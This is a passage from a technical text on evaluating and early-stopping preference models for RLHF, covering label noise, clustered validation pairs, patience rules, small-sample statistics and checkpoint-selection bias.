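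The datasets differ in too many ways to identify a cause. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. HelpSteer3 combines graded judgments from several people, while Anthropic's labels are single choices between two answers.

Le and colleagues also tested whether early stopping on held-out pairs from the training source improves accuracy on other datasets. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3 pairs labeled by a weaker preference model. Compared with training for three full epochs, early stopping raised accuracy by 0.8 points on HelpSteer3, 1.5 on UltraFeedback and 2.3 on Anthropic Helpful. So early stopping can improve transfer even when the validation set doesn't measure it. But the early-stopped model still reached only 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, against 61.0% for the model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels. With a different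 family of models, the early-stopped model was no more accurate than the weaker model that labeled its training data, even on HelpSteer3.

### What label noise does to measured accuracy

Validation labels contain mistakes too. Suppose a model picks the truly better answer with probability *a*, and a random share *e* of the labels is flipped. The model matches the recorded label either when it is right and the label is intact, or when it is wrong and the label is flipped:

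measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

If a fraction *e* of the held-out labels are flipped at random, the measured gain in accuracy is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With *e* = 0.25, a rise from 80% to 82% shows up as a rise from 65% to 66%. Random flips don't change which of two checkpoints looks better on average, but when they halve the difference, a developer needs about four times as many pairs to detect it as reliably.

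Labeller agreement gives an estimate of *e*. If two labellers each err independently with probability *e*, they agree with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*², so

1 − 2e = √(2 × agreement − 1)

InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% gives *e* = 0.16, so a real gain of two points appears as 1.3 points. A separate group of labellers, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so their labels would show slightly more of a real gain.

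*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If both groups were equally unreliable, the error rate *e* is about 0.25 for each. If the researchers were always right, *e* is 0.37 for the crowd workers, and a two-point gain in true accuracy shrinks to about half a point when measured on their labels.

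The formula assumes that every pair is equally easy to mislabel. Under that assumption, a perfect model would score 84% if people agreed 72.6% of the time. At the other extreme, people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. They would then have to be split on 55% of pairs to produce the same agreement rate, and a perfect model would score only 72.6%. A plateau near the agreement rate therefore doesn't show whether a model can still improve. InstructGPT's 72.4% could mean that the model had nothing left to learn, or that it still disagreed with the majority on one pair in six.

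Several labels per pair would help to tell these cases apart, but they are an inefficient way to detect small gains. With *e* = 0.25, the majority of three labels is wrong 16% of the time. A thousand pairs with three labels each are therefore about as sensitive as 1,900 pairs with one label each, but require 3,000 labels. If new pairs are cheap, it makes sense to collect repeated labels on a small sample to estimate agreement, and spend the rest of the budget on new pairs.

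### Validation sets cleaned by a stronger model

Developers can also use a stronger model to relabel the validation set. Wang, Zheng and colleagues did this with Anthropic's HH comparisons. They first trained ten preference models on the same pairs in different orders and averaged the ten margins for each pair. The average was negative on about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even after training on the pair.

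They then compared the validation labels with GPT-4's. On the 500 validation pairs with the highest average margins, GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label 95.6% of the time. Near a margin of zero it agreed 54.4% of the time, and on the 500 pairs with the lowest margins it agreed 16.4% of the time. The ten models had learned from human labels, not from GPT-4, so their agreement with GPT-4 suggests that many of the lowest-ranked labels were mistakes.

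Wang, Zheng and colleagues tracked later training runs on three validation sets: the original, one with GPT-4's labels, and the pairs on which the two sets of labels agreed. On the original set, the ordinary preference model beat models trained on corrected labels. Its accuracy peaked at around step 4,500, near the end of the first epoch, and then declined. On the other two sets, its accuracy fluctuated widely, while the models trained on corrected labels were steadier and did better overall. The researchers conclude that the ordinary model was overfitting to noise.

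Random label noise can't fully explain why the ordinary model came out ahead on the original validation set. Flipping validation labels at random shrinks the difference between two models but doesn't reverse it, except by chance. The ordinary model must have learned a pattern that also appears in the original validation labels, such as a habit common among the crowd workers. Only people can judge whether that pattern is an error or a legitimate preference that GPT-4 doesn't share.

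Cleaning a validation set with a model risks making the set measure agreement with that model's preferences. Keeping only the pairs on which people and the model agree doesn't remove the risk. Suppose the human labels on 1,000 pairs are all correct, and the shorter answer is better in 300 of them. The cleaning model favors longer answers, so it agrees with the human label on 60% of those 300 pairs and 90% of the other 700. The shorter answer is now better in only 22% of the remaining pairs. A preference model that always picks the longer answer scores 70% on the full set and 78% on the cleaned one.

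GPT-4 was also the main judge of the final policies in this study, so any of its preferences that entered through the labels could have looked like an improvement. The team checked GPT-4 against people on comparisons of this kind and found 91% agreement, close to the 93% between people. But agreement that high implies that these cases were much clearer than the typical HH pair, so it is weak evidence about the disputed ones. It is safer to use the stronger model to find suspicious labels and have people judge a random sample of those comparisons without seeing the original label or the model's.

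### Why 36 pairs from one prompt are not 36 observations

Pairs from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, for the same reason that developers batch them together in training. If the preference model misunderstands a prompt, it may misjudge most of the answers. Survey statisticians measure the cost with the design effect. For *m* pairs per prompt it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the model's results on two pairs from the same prompt, with each result counted as 1 if correct and 0 if not. Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent pairs that would measure accuracy equally precisely.

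With 100 prompts, 36 pairs per prompt and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 8, so the 3,600 pairs have an effective sample size of 450. One pair from each of 450 prompts would give the same effective size. Ranking more answers per prompt would barely help, because the effective size can never exceed 100/0.2 = 500.

Some correlation is unavoidable because pairs from the same ranking share answers. For a model that scores *K* ranked answers at random, the design effect is exactly (2*K* + 5)/9. With nine answers this is about 2.6, so the 36 pairs from each ranking give about as much information as 14 independent pairs. Real models are less accurate on some prompts than others, which should raise the design effect further.

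Users form clusters as well. At InstructGPT's limit of 200 prompts per user, a correlation of just 0.02 between prompts from the same user gives a design effect of 5. Resampling whole prompts or whole users, instead of pairs, accounts for this clustering when estimating uncertainty. A comparison of two checkpoints depends on the correlation in the difference between their results on each pair, which may be higher or lower than the correlation in either one's accuracy.

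Pooling all the pairs also distorts the average when rankings differ in length, because a ranking of nine answers gets six times the weight of a ranking of four. Averaging within each prompt first avoids this.

### Watching a second validation set

The evidence on shifted data is a good reason to add a second validation set from another source. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses both kinds of data in its final tests, with 2,000 held-out pairs from the training source and RewardBench 2 as the outside benchmark. A developer who uses an outside benchmark to decide when to stop training needs a different one for the final test.

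A second held-out set can reveal a bias that raises accuracy on the first. The preferred answer was the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in Le and colleagues' three helpfulness datasets, but in only 34% to 43% in their three harmlessness datasets. A model that increasingly favoured longer answers would therefore tend to become more accurate on the helpfulness sets and less accurate on the harmlessness sets. But harmlessness is a different criterion, so a fall there could have other causes. Pairs judged on the same criterion as the first set, but in which the shorter answer is usually preferred, would give clearer evidence.

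Differences in taste are harder to cover. In *RMGAP* (2026), Zhou and Li tested 24 preference models on answers written in four styles, with prompts that called for different preferences. The best model picked the right answer 49.27% of the time. The models chose among more than two answers, so that figure isn't comparable with accuracy on pairs, but it shows that a test built around one shared preference may reveal little about users who want something else.

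When the two sets disagree, changes in accuracy during training matter more than its level. A constant gap may only mean that one set has noisier labels or harder pairs. If accuracy on the second set peaks and then falls while accuracy on the first keeps rising, an earlier checkpoint may be better. If accuracy on the second set never rises much above 50%, no stopping time will help.

Between these cases, the choice of checkpoint depends on which answers the preference model will judge. Suppose that from one checkpoint to the next, accuracy rises from 74% to 75% on the training source and falls from 66% to 64% on the second source. The earlier checkpoint is better if more than a third of the answers the model will judge resemble the second source. Label noise changes that threshold. If *e* is 0.16 on the first set and 0.25 on the second, the true changes in accuracy are about +1.5 and −4 points,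 and the threshold drops to 27%.

The developer should fix these weights before training, since afterwards it is tempting to trust whichever set gives the more welcome result. If the disagreement is larger than chance would explain, the developer should also read a few dozen of the pairs on which the two checkpoints differ. The second source's labellers may have followed different instructions, and if so, the later checkpoint may be correct where it differs from their labels.

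## Patience rules and noise in small validation sets

How well a patience rule works depends on how large the noise in validation results is relative to real changes in the model. With only a hundred validation pairs, the noise is usually much larger.

### The patience algorithm

Before training, the developer chooses an evaluation interval, a patience *p*, a minimum improvement and a maximum length for the run. With validation loss as the measure, the rule works like this:

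1. Set the counter to zero, with no best value yet.
2. Train for one interval, then measure the validation loss.
3. If this is the first result, or if it beats the best value by more than the minimum improvement, record it as the new best value, save the checkpoint and reset the counter to zero.
4. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
5. If the counter has reached *p*, or the run has reached its maximum length, stop. If not, go back to step 2.
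6. Return the saved checkpoint.

Suppose the patience is three, the minimum improvement is zero, and the losses are 0.66, 0.64, 0.65, 0.63, 0.64, 0.65 and 0.64. The rule stops after the seventh evaluation and returns the fourth checkpoint, so the developer can't know whether the eighth loss would have been lower, such as 0.61.

Step 6, rolling the model back to its best checkpoint, is easy to miss. *path_boost*, a package for making predictions about graphs, has a separate setting for it (*path_boost*, 2026). Without the rollback, the developer gets a model that has trained for *p* intervals past its best result.

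Step 3 leaves two choices unstated. The first is whether a tie counts as an improvement. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) define patience so that it doesn't. Ties are rare with log loss but common with accuracy on a small set. The second is which earlier result to compare a new one with when the minimum improvement is above zero. Suppose the minimum is 0.01 and the loss falls by 0.004 at every evaluation. If the software updates the best value only when an improvement reaches the minimum, the third fall brings the total to 0.012 and resets the counter. If it updates the best value at every new low, no single fall is large enough, and the rule stops a model that is improving steadily.

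### Prechelt's stopping criteria

The classic measurements of how much patience lengthens training come from small networks. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, compared 14 stopping rules on 1,296 training runs, covering 12 problems and 12 network designs. The datasets had 214 to 7,200 examples, and a quarter of each was used for validation, so the validation sets had about 50 to 1,800 examples.

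The rules belong to three families:

- GL (generalisation loss) stops when the validation error is more than a set percentage above its lowest value so far. GL2 stops at 2%.
- PQ (progress quotient) divides that percentage by a measure of how fast the training error is still changing, and stops when the quotient passes a threshold. It tolerates a worse validation error while training is moving quickly.
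- UP stops when the validation error has risen several times in a row, measured every five epochs. UP3 needs three successive rises.

Every rule returns the checkpoint with the lowest validation error up to the stopping point. The table gives training time and test error relative to GL2. The last column gives the share of runs in which the rule matched the lowest validation error found by any of the 14 rules.

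| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP2 | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP3 | 1.26 | 1.003 | 63% |
| UP4 | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| UP6 | 2.38 | 0.990 | 74% |
| PQ3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |

The slowest rule in the table gives about 4% lower test error than the fastest but takes four times as long. In hindsight, much of the extra time is wasted. Training with UP2 lasted on average 28% longer than it took to reach the checkpoint the rule returned, and training with PQ3 lasted more than three times as long as it took to reach its checkpoint.

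One validation curve from a glass dataset shows why the gain is so small. It had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at around epoch 400. The first deep minimum came at epoch 45, and the lowest, at epoch 205, was only 1.1% better. Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, a book chapter on the same experiments, recommends a fast rule unless an improvement of that size is worth a large increase in training time.

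That advice needs adjusting for preference models. Prechelt's runs could last 3,000 epochs, whereas a preference model usually trains for one to three, so waiting longer can't add nearly as much training time. The 4% is also an average over networks and tasks very different from those in preference modeling.

None of the three families exactly matches the patience rule. UP comes closest, but it compares each result with the previous one instead of the best, so a single fall resets it even if the error is still well above its minimum. Three successive rises require four results in ascending order. If the true error is flat and the results vary only because of noise, any four consecutive results have a 1 in 24 chance of being in that order, or about 4%. A patience of three stops much sooner on such a curve, as the next calculations show.

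### The size of the noise

If a preference model's true accuracy is *p* and the validation set has *n* independent pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that is right 70% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 4.3 percentage points with 113 validation pairs, 1.4 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. Measured accuracy usually falls within two standard errors of the true value, so this model could score 62% or 78% on 113 pairs.

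Fortunately, a stopping rule doesn't need to know the accuracy, only whether it has changed. Neighbouring checkpoints face the same pairs and agree on most of them, so much of the luck in which pairs the developer happened to hold out cancels. Only the pairs on which one checkpoint is right and the other wrong affect the difference. If these make up a share *d* of the set, the standard error of the difference is about

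√(d/n)

With *d* = 8% and 113 pairs, this is 2.7 points. Treating the two results as coming from separate sets of pairs would give 6.1 points, and a developer would need about five times as many pairs to make up for ignoring the pairing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding for language-model tests, that pairing can make a comparison several times more powerful. It also cites evidence that typical test pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

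The paired calculation requires the developer to save each checkpoint's result on every pair, which takes almost no space. For log loss, the standard error of the difference is the standard deviation of the per-pair changes in loss, divided by √*n*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives versions of these formulas for clustered results, such as those from several pairs that share a prompt.

If two checkpoints disagree on 8% of 113 validation pairs, they disagree on nine. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is then about 2.7 points, which is a lot. If the checkpoints are equally good, each is equally likely to be right on any of the nine pairs, and the later one will be right on at least seven of them 9% of the time. That would look like a gain of at least 4.4 points.

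### False stops

Suppose the model improves by half a percentage point per evaluation, and 8% of the 113 pairs change between right and wrong each time. The expected gain is then less than a fifth of its standard error, and by the normal approximation, the next evaluation fails to show an improvement about 43% of the time. Exact ties occur in about 13% of comparisons, and if the rule counts every tie as a failure, the failure rate rises to about 49%.

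A patience of three gives the model three chances to beat its best result, but these chances aren't independent because all three results are compared with the same best value. If that value was lucky, all three are likely to fall short. Suppose each checkpoint's result has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so that the difference between two results again has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Ignoring ties, the chance that the second, third and fourth results all fall below the first is about 13%. In those runs, the rule stops training as early as it can and returns the first checkpoint. If the model would have kept improving until the tenth evaluation, the developer loses 4.5 points of accuracy.

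Runs that continue past the fourth evaluation can still stop too early. If noise makes a measured accuracy 1.9 points too high, the true accuracy needs nearly four more evaluations to reach that value. A patience of three ends the run before then unless noise also raises a later checkpoint's result enough to reset the count.

### A flat curve

A flat curve shows how little evidence a run of disappointing results provides. Suppose the true accuracy has stopped changing and the noise is exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the results is equally likely. After *k* evaluations, the developer waits for *p* more. The best of all *k* + *p* results is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that it came among the first *k*, and that the *p* new ones bring no new best, is

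k/(k + p)

Suppose the validation curve is flat and the noise is independent between evaluations. With a patience of three, if evaluation n sets a new best score, the chance that none of the next three beats it is n/(n + 3). This is 25% after the first evaluation, 50% after the third, 75% after the ninth and 90% after the 27th. Applying the formula step by step gives the distribution of stopping times. Training stops after 6.25 evaluations on average, and by the tenth evaluation in 95% of runs.

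Stopping after three validation results without a new best is harmless if the curve would have stayed flat. But three such results are about what one would expect on a plateau, so they are poor evidence that the model has started to get worse, and they can't show that the plateau is permanent.

A fixed patience also becomes stricter as the run goes on, because new checkpoints have to beat the best result so far, and the best of 27 results is usually luckier than the best of three. If checkpoints differ only by noise, keeping the chance of a new best within the patience window at 50% would require a patience equal to the number of evaluations already done. A developer who wants the rule to stay equally strict could therefore set the patience to a fixed fraction of that number.

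Noise can also prolong training. On a flat curve, after *k* evaluations, the chance of a new best within the next *p* is *p*/(*k* + *p*). After ten evaluations, that is 23% with a patience of three and 50% with a patience of ten. Each chance peak resets the counter and replaces the saved checkpoint, although the new checkpoint is no better, or slightly worse if the model is slowly overfitting. A longer patience therefore makes premature stops less likely but adds needless training.

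### What a patience of three means

The effect of a patience rule depends heavily on the evaluation interval. Li and colleagues trained the harm-recovery preference model on 1,017 pairs, held out 113, and used a patience of three evaluations. At a batch size of eight, an epoch takes 128 steps, so the maximum of three epochs takes 384. They don't report how often they evaluated, so three evaluations could span very different numbers of steps.

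| Steps between evaluations | Evaluations in three epochs | Earliest possible stop |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3 | Never before the end |
| 64 | 6 | End of the second epoch |
| 32 | 12 | End of the first epoch |
| 10 | 38 | A third of the way through the first epoch |

With one evaluation per epoch, the patience rule can't stop training early, because the first result sets the best value and only two more follow. It only picks the best of three checkpoints. With an evaluation every ten steps, the rule could stop training at step 40, just after the learning rate finishes its planned 38-step rise from zero.

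The evaluation loss, which decided when to stop, is noisy as well. The labellers disagreed so often that even a perfect model might beat guessing by only 0.08. On 113 pairs the standard error of its mean loss would be 0.035, so that lead is only about two standard errors, and the changes between one checkpoint and the next are much smaller than that. (Those changes have less noise too, thanks to the pairing.)

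A patience stated in epochs instead of evaluations may still need to change with model size. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best stopping point for language models trained repeatedly on the same text fell from 21 epochs to six as the models grew. A patience of five epochs would be about a quarter of the useful run for the smallest of those models and nearly all of it for the largest. Preference models may not follow the same pattern, but a developer who moves to a larger one shouldn't assume the old patience still fits.

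### Larger validation sets

More pairs are the most direct remedy. For a true gain to equal two standard errors, the validation set needs

n = 4d/gain²

With *d* = 10%, detecting a one-point gain requires 4,000 pairs, and detecting a half-point gain requires 16,000. Mislabelled pairs and several pairs per prompt increase these numbers.

If the true gain is exactly two standard errors, the measured gain falls below that threshold half the time. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, treats an 80% chance of detection as the usual target. Detecting a one-point gain that often takes about 7,900 pairs, again with *d* = 10%.

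Li and colleagues had 1,130 pairs in all, so no split would have been large enough. When data is scarce, cross-validation can use each pair for both training and validation. *Practical Fine-Tuning of Autoregressive Models on Limited Handwritten Texts* (2025) applies this to models that read handwriting. The method divides the data into four parts, trains four times with a different part held out each time, and averages the four validation curves. The final run then trains for the number of epochs at which the average is lowest.

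Ten-fold cross-validation would base the harm-recovery curve on all 1,130 pairs instead of 113, reducing the standard error of accuracy from 4.3 percentage points to about 1.4. Each run took 20 to 30 minutes on one GPU, so ten would take three to five hours. The average curve shows how long such runs should generally last, but it can't be used to detect a problem specific to the final run.

Developers can also hold out a single validation set, find a stopping time, and then retrain from scratch on the training and validation data combined, as Prechelt recommends for real applications. But *Optimization Variance* (2021) points out that the best stopping time on part of the data may not be the best on all of it. Because retraining uses the validation pairs, only the test set is left for checking the result.

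### Smoothing, thresholds and rarer evaluations

The other adjustments need no extra pairs, and some work better than others.

Smoothing replaces each result with the average of the last few. With a window of three, each new average differs from the previous one by a third of the gap between the newest result and the one three evaluations earlier. The real improvement over three evaluations is three times the improvement over one, so a third of it is still half a point. If the noise in each result is independent, smoothing cuts the noise in the difference from 2.7 points to 0.9. The chance that the next evaluation shows no improvement drops from 43% to 29%.

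Smoothing helps less if the changes last. When a pair flips from right to wrong and stays wrong, the error carries over into later results instead of averaging out. If every change lasted, the figure would be 37%. Real training runs presumably fall between the two. Smoothing also delays the response to real overfitting, since the average describes the model as it was one evaluation ago.

Requiring a minimum improvement does little to separate progress from noise. On a flat curve with a standard error of 2.7 points, the next result beats the current one 50% of the time, and requiring a gain of at least one point lowers this to 35%. For a model that is improving by half a point per evaluation, the same requirement lowers the chance from 57% to 43%, so it removes false and genuine improvements in nearly equal numbers. A threshold makes more sense as a way to decide when progress is too slow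 to justify the computing time. With a patience of three and a threshold of one point, for example, the developer is in effect requiring a gain of about a third of a point per evaluation.

Evaluating less often gives the model more time to improve between results. At a quarter of the original frequency, the expected gain is two points instead of half a point. If *d* stays at 8%, the chance that the next result shows no improvement falls from 43% to 23%. In practice *d* will rise, because checkpoints further apart disagree on more pairs, but even if it quadrupled to 32%, the chance would be 35%. The drawback is that the developer has fewer checkpoints to choose from. The developer should also reconsider the patience, since three evaluations now cover four times as much training.

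### Accumulating evidence from each pair

A patience counter records only whether each result beat the previous best, so it treats a drop of one pair the same as a drop of 20. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, use the individual outcomes instead. They study systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts or written instructions and test each new version against the current one on a fixed validation set.

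Their rule works like a series of bets that worthwhile progress has ended. The developer first decides on the smallest gain worth having, ε, which was one percentage point in most of their experiments. A stake of 1 is then multiplied, for each validation item, by

1 + λ(ε − x)

where *x* is +1 if the new version corrects a mistake, −1 if it introduces one and 0 if nothing changes, and λ is the size of the bet. As long as the true gain is at least ε, the stake isn't expected to grow. The rule starts a fresh stake at every round, so that early progress doesn't weigh against later evidence of a stall, and stops when any stake reaches 20. Under the method's assumptions, if worthwhile gains never end, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 rounds.

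On one question-answering task with 200 validation items, the early-stopping rule ended the run after four rounds instead of the planned 40. The shortened run used 91.6% fewer tokens than the full run and had a test accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 82.0%. On a spreadsheet task where accuracy kept rising, the rule never stopped the run.

For a preference model, the method shows how much evidence a small validation set can supply. Suppose the model has stopped improving, 8% of pairs still change at each evaluation (*d* = 0.08), and ε is one percentage point (0.01). With the best choice of λ, the logarithm of the stake grows by about ε²/(2*d*) per pair. The stake then reaches 20 after about five evaluations on 1,000 pairs, but takes about 42 evaluations on 113 pairs, which is more than most preference-model runs contain. A developer with 113 pairs can't wait for strong evidence of a stall, and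 has to choose a usefully short patience mostly on budget.

The guarantee is also harder to apply to checkpoints, because it requires the expected gain, given everything seen so far, to stay at or above ε. Consecutive checkpoints of one model tend to make the same mistakes on the same pairs, so a lucky result in one round makes a gain in the next less likely. Yin and colleagues tested the rule on prompts and instructions, where the same problem could arise, but not on preference model training.

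### Training for the full budget before choosing

A developer can avoid false stops by training to the planned end, saving every checkpoint, and choosing one afterwards. Apicella and colleagues compared this with a patience of 20 epochs on the same training runs. They measured each method's relative shortfall in test performance against the best checkpoint of the whole run.

On 26 tabular datasets, with networks trained on ordinary log loss, the shortfall in test accuracy was above 10.4% in one run in 20 when validation accuracy was used to choose the checkpoint after the full run. When validation accuracy was also used to decide when to stop, the shortfall was above 19.8% in one run in 20. With validation loss, the two figures were 12.5% and 17.1%, so accuracy was better than loss for choosing among finished checkpoints but worse for deciding when to stop. One likely reason is that accuracy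 moves in steps and often ties, so the patience counter can run out while the loss is still falling slowly.

The smallest of these datasets had about 1,000 examples, with roughly 135 used for validation, similar to the harm-recovery set. But the runs lasted up to 20,000 epochs, so a patience of 20 epochs was a thousandth of the maximum, a smaller proportion than is ever used for a preference model. Patience made much less difference on two image datasets, where the shortfall from stopping on accuracy rose from 1.8% to 3.0% and the shortfall from stopping on loss stayed at 18.3%. The study included no language models and did not vary the size of the validation set.

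For most preference models, training to the end is still the better choice. InstructGPT's preference model took just over 500 updates to train, and Li and colleagues' took at most half an hour. Stopping such short runs early saves little, and a false stop can affect everything the developer later trains against the model's scores. Training to the end also lets the learning rate complete its planned decline. A patience rule is more useful when a run is long or when a developer is comparing many settings and wants to abandon the poor ones. However, training to the end leaves more checkpoints to choose from, which makes it more likely that the developer will select one that scored well by chance.

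### Stopping without a validation set

Holding out pairs leaves fewer for training, so several researchers have looked for a stopping signal in the training process itself. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, compare the gradient with its own sampling error. Even at the ideal weights, the gradient on a finite training set wouldn't be exactly zero, because the examples are a random sample. Once the gradient is no larger than this chance effect, it probably reflects the peculiarities of the sample. For *M* training examples, the rule stops when the average over all parameters of

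M × gradient² / variance

falls below 1, where the variance is that of the gradient from one example to the next.

This rule differs from watching the training margin or loss because it uses the disagreement between examples. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 73 prefer the first, so the ideal margin is 1. The rule stops training at a margin of 0.78, once the model's probability is within about 0.044 of 0.73, which is slightly early but sensible.

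A parameter that affects only one training pair contributes exactly 1 to the average, however large its gradient. Memorising single pairs therefore can't keep the average above the threshold, and the decision depends on parameters that several pairs share. Several pairs from one prompt would distort the result, because their gradients are similar and the real sampling error is larger than the formula assumes. Computing the variance between prompts instead of pairs would help.

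In one experiment, Mahsereci and colleagues had 200 medical records for training a classifier. When they held out 60 for validation, the validation loss fell throughout the run and never triggered a stop, although the test loss had begun to rise. Their own rule needs no validation set, and it stopped training at an acceptable point, though not the best one. Because that model trained on all 200 records, its test loss at that point was lower than the model trained on 140 ever reached.

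The comparison came out differently with plenty of data. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, using a validation set of 10,000 images stopped training at almost exactly the right time. The gradient rule did as well or better in three runs with small batches, but stopped training too soon when every step used the whole dataset. The rule is based on the assumption that training passes through a better model before it fits the data completely. If the model isn't going to overfit, the rule still stops training and leaves the model undertrained.

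Other stopping signals have had some success. *Optimization Variance* measures how much the model's updates vary between batches, smooths this over ten epochs, and uses a patience of ten. Its stopping points were generally close to those found by applying the same patience to test accuracy. *Rethinking Neural Networks With Benford's Law* (2021) uses a statistic based on the leading digits of a network's weights. In its experiments, training on all the data and stopping on that statistic gave clearly higher test accuracy than holding out a validation set of even the best size.

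These experiments used much smaller models than today's preference models, and none used human preferences. A preference model is usually a fine-tuned language model that trains for only a few epochs, so a signal smoothed over ten epochs would need to be adapted. All of the methods measure fit to the training source, so they would miss a bias shared by its labellers.

Developers with very few pairs can use a simpler method and base the length of a run on earlier runs. The handwriting researchers averaged the fine-tuning curves of 26 earlier writers to choose the number of epochs for a new writer. A team that regularly trains preference models could do the same with its past runs, as long as the model size, batch size, learning rate and kind of comparison stay roughly the same.

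## Choosing the best checkpoint and reusing the validation set

A developer who saves every checkpoint and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy will usually overestimate how good that checkpoint is. It scored highest partly because it happened to suit the validation pairs, and that advantage won't carry over to new pairs.

### How far the best score overshoots

Suppose a run produces ten checkpoints that each judge 70% of new pairs correctly, and a developer tests them on 1,000 validation pairs. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the ten errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, or about 72.2%. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) points out that each measurement is unbiased before the choice. The bias comes only from picking the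 highest.

In practice the checkpoints share much of their error because they face the same pairs, and only the errors that differ between them create the bias. For normally distributed errors with any pattern of correlation, de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, give the expected maximum. If any two checkpoints differ in correctness on the same share *d* of the *n* pairs, their result becomes

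expected excess = g(K) × √(d/(2n))

where g(K) is the average of the largest of *K* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten checkpoints, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With *d* = 8%, the excess in the example is 1.0 points instead of 2.2. The shared error is still in the reported accuracy, but it is as likely to lower the figure as to raise it.

The formula describes the worst case, in which the checkpoints are equally good. When they differ in quality, the excess is smaller because chance has less effect on which one scores highest, but the developer can pick a worse checkpoint. If one checkpoint is a percentage point better than another and *d* is 8%, the worse one scores higher about 13% of the time on 1,000 pairs and 36% of the time on 113. Averaged over all choices, the resulting loss is 0.13 or 0.36 points, much less than the error in the reported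 score.

### Sweeps, seeds and public benchmarks

Developers often use one validation set to compare many runs that differ in learning rate, mixture of data sources and random seed. The seed sets the order of the data and the starting values of new weights. Five learning rates, five mixtures and four seeds make 100 models, or 1,000 if the developer considers ten checkpoints from each run. Models from separate runs should rank more pairs differently than neighbouring checkpoints do, so the table assumes they differ on 20% of pairs for the sweeps and 8% for the single run.

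| Models compared | Excess on 113 pairs | Excess on 1,000 pairs | Excess on 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 checkpoints of one run | 2.9 points | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 100 runs | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 models from a sweep | 9.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Going from 100 models to 1,000 increases the excess by less than a third, while cutting the validation set to a tenth of its size more than triples it.

Unequal tuning also distorts comparisons between methods. If two methods are equally good, but a developer tries 50 versions of the new one and five of the old one on 1,000 pairs, the new one will seem about 1.1 points better.

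The same bias affects public benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 when developers use them to choose models. The top entry on a leaderboard is the best of many models, and its developers may have picked it from many more. Public models differ widely in quality, so luck probably explains little of the gap between the top and the middle, though it can easily decide the order of the leading few. Choosing training data because it raised a benchmark score also risks teaching the model preferences specific to that benchmark, which fresh pairs from the same source wouldn't reveal.

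### Overfitting the choice itself

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that tuning can make a model worse while its validation results improve. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 points each. For each dataset, they adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to lower its cross-validation error. That error fell throughout, but the average error on new data fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as it does when a model trains for too long.

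The cause is variance in the validation result, and Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias. A measure that is always five points too low still ranks the best model first, but random errors of five points often change the ranking, even if they average to zero. With the same training data and different random validation sets of 64 examples, tuning produced models ranging from severely underfitted to severely overfitted. With 256 examples, the chosen settings clustered much more tightly around the best ones.

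Tuning more settings makes the problem worse. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that had one scale setting for all its inputs with a version that had one for each input. The second version can reproduce the first, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 inputs, the second version had the lower cross-validation error but misclassified 22.8% of test cases, against 16.7% for the first. Tuning a data mixture carries a similar risk, because each source of preference pairs adds a weight.

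More recent evidence suggests that serious harm occurs but is not typical. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed published records of tuning runs, leaving out the many in which tuning had hardly helped. In about 60% of the rest, the final choice was as good on test data as any configuration that had earlier led on validation data. In about 10%, it was worse than the first configuration tried. In one large set of runs, when tuning went too far, it lost less than half as much of the achievable gain with log loss as with accuracy. This is another reason to prefer log loss, or its refitted version, on a small validation set.

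### When one result shapes the next run

Within a single run, the checkpoints don't depend on the validation set unless the developer uses it to adjust training. Early stopping therefore picks from a fixed list, and the upward bias in the chosen checkpoint's validation score grows only slowly with the length of the list. Reusing the validation set is riskier when a developer looks at the results, changes the data or the method, and tests again on the same pairs, which statisticians call adaptive reuse.

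Suppose the labels on 1,000 pairs are coin flips, and a developer tests 100 models that guess at random. The best one will score about 54%. If the developer instead reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100, the measured accuracy will be about 60%, because each model now has a slight edge on these particular pairs and the vote combines those edges. Accuracy on new pairs is still 50%. Keeping every small change to the data that raised the validation score inflates measured accuracy in a similar way, though less efficiently.

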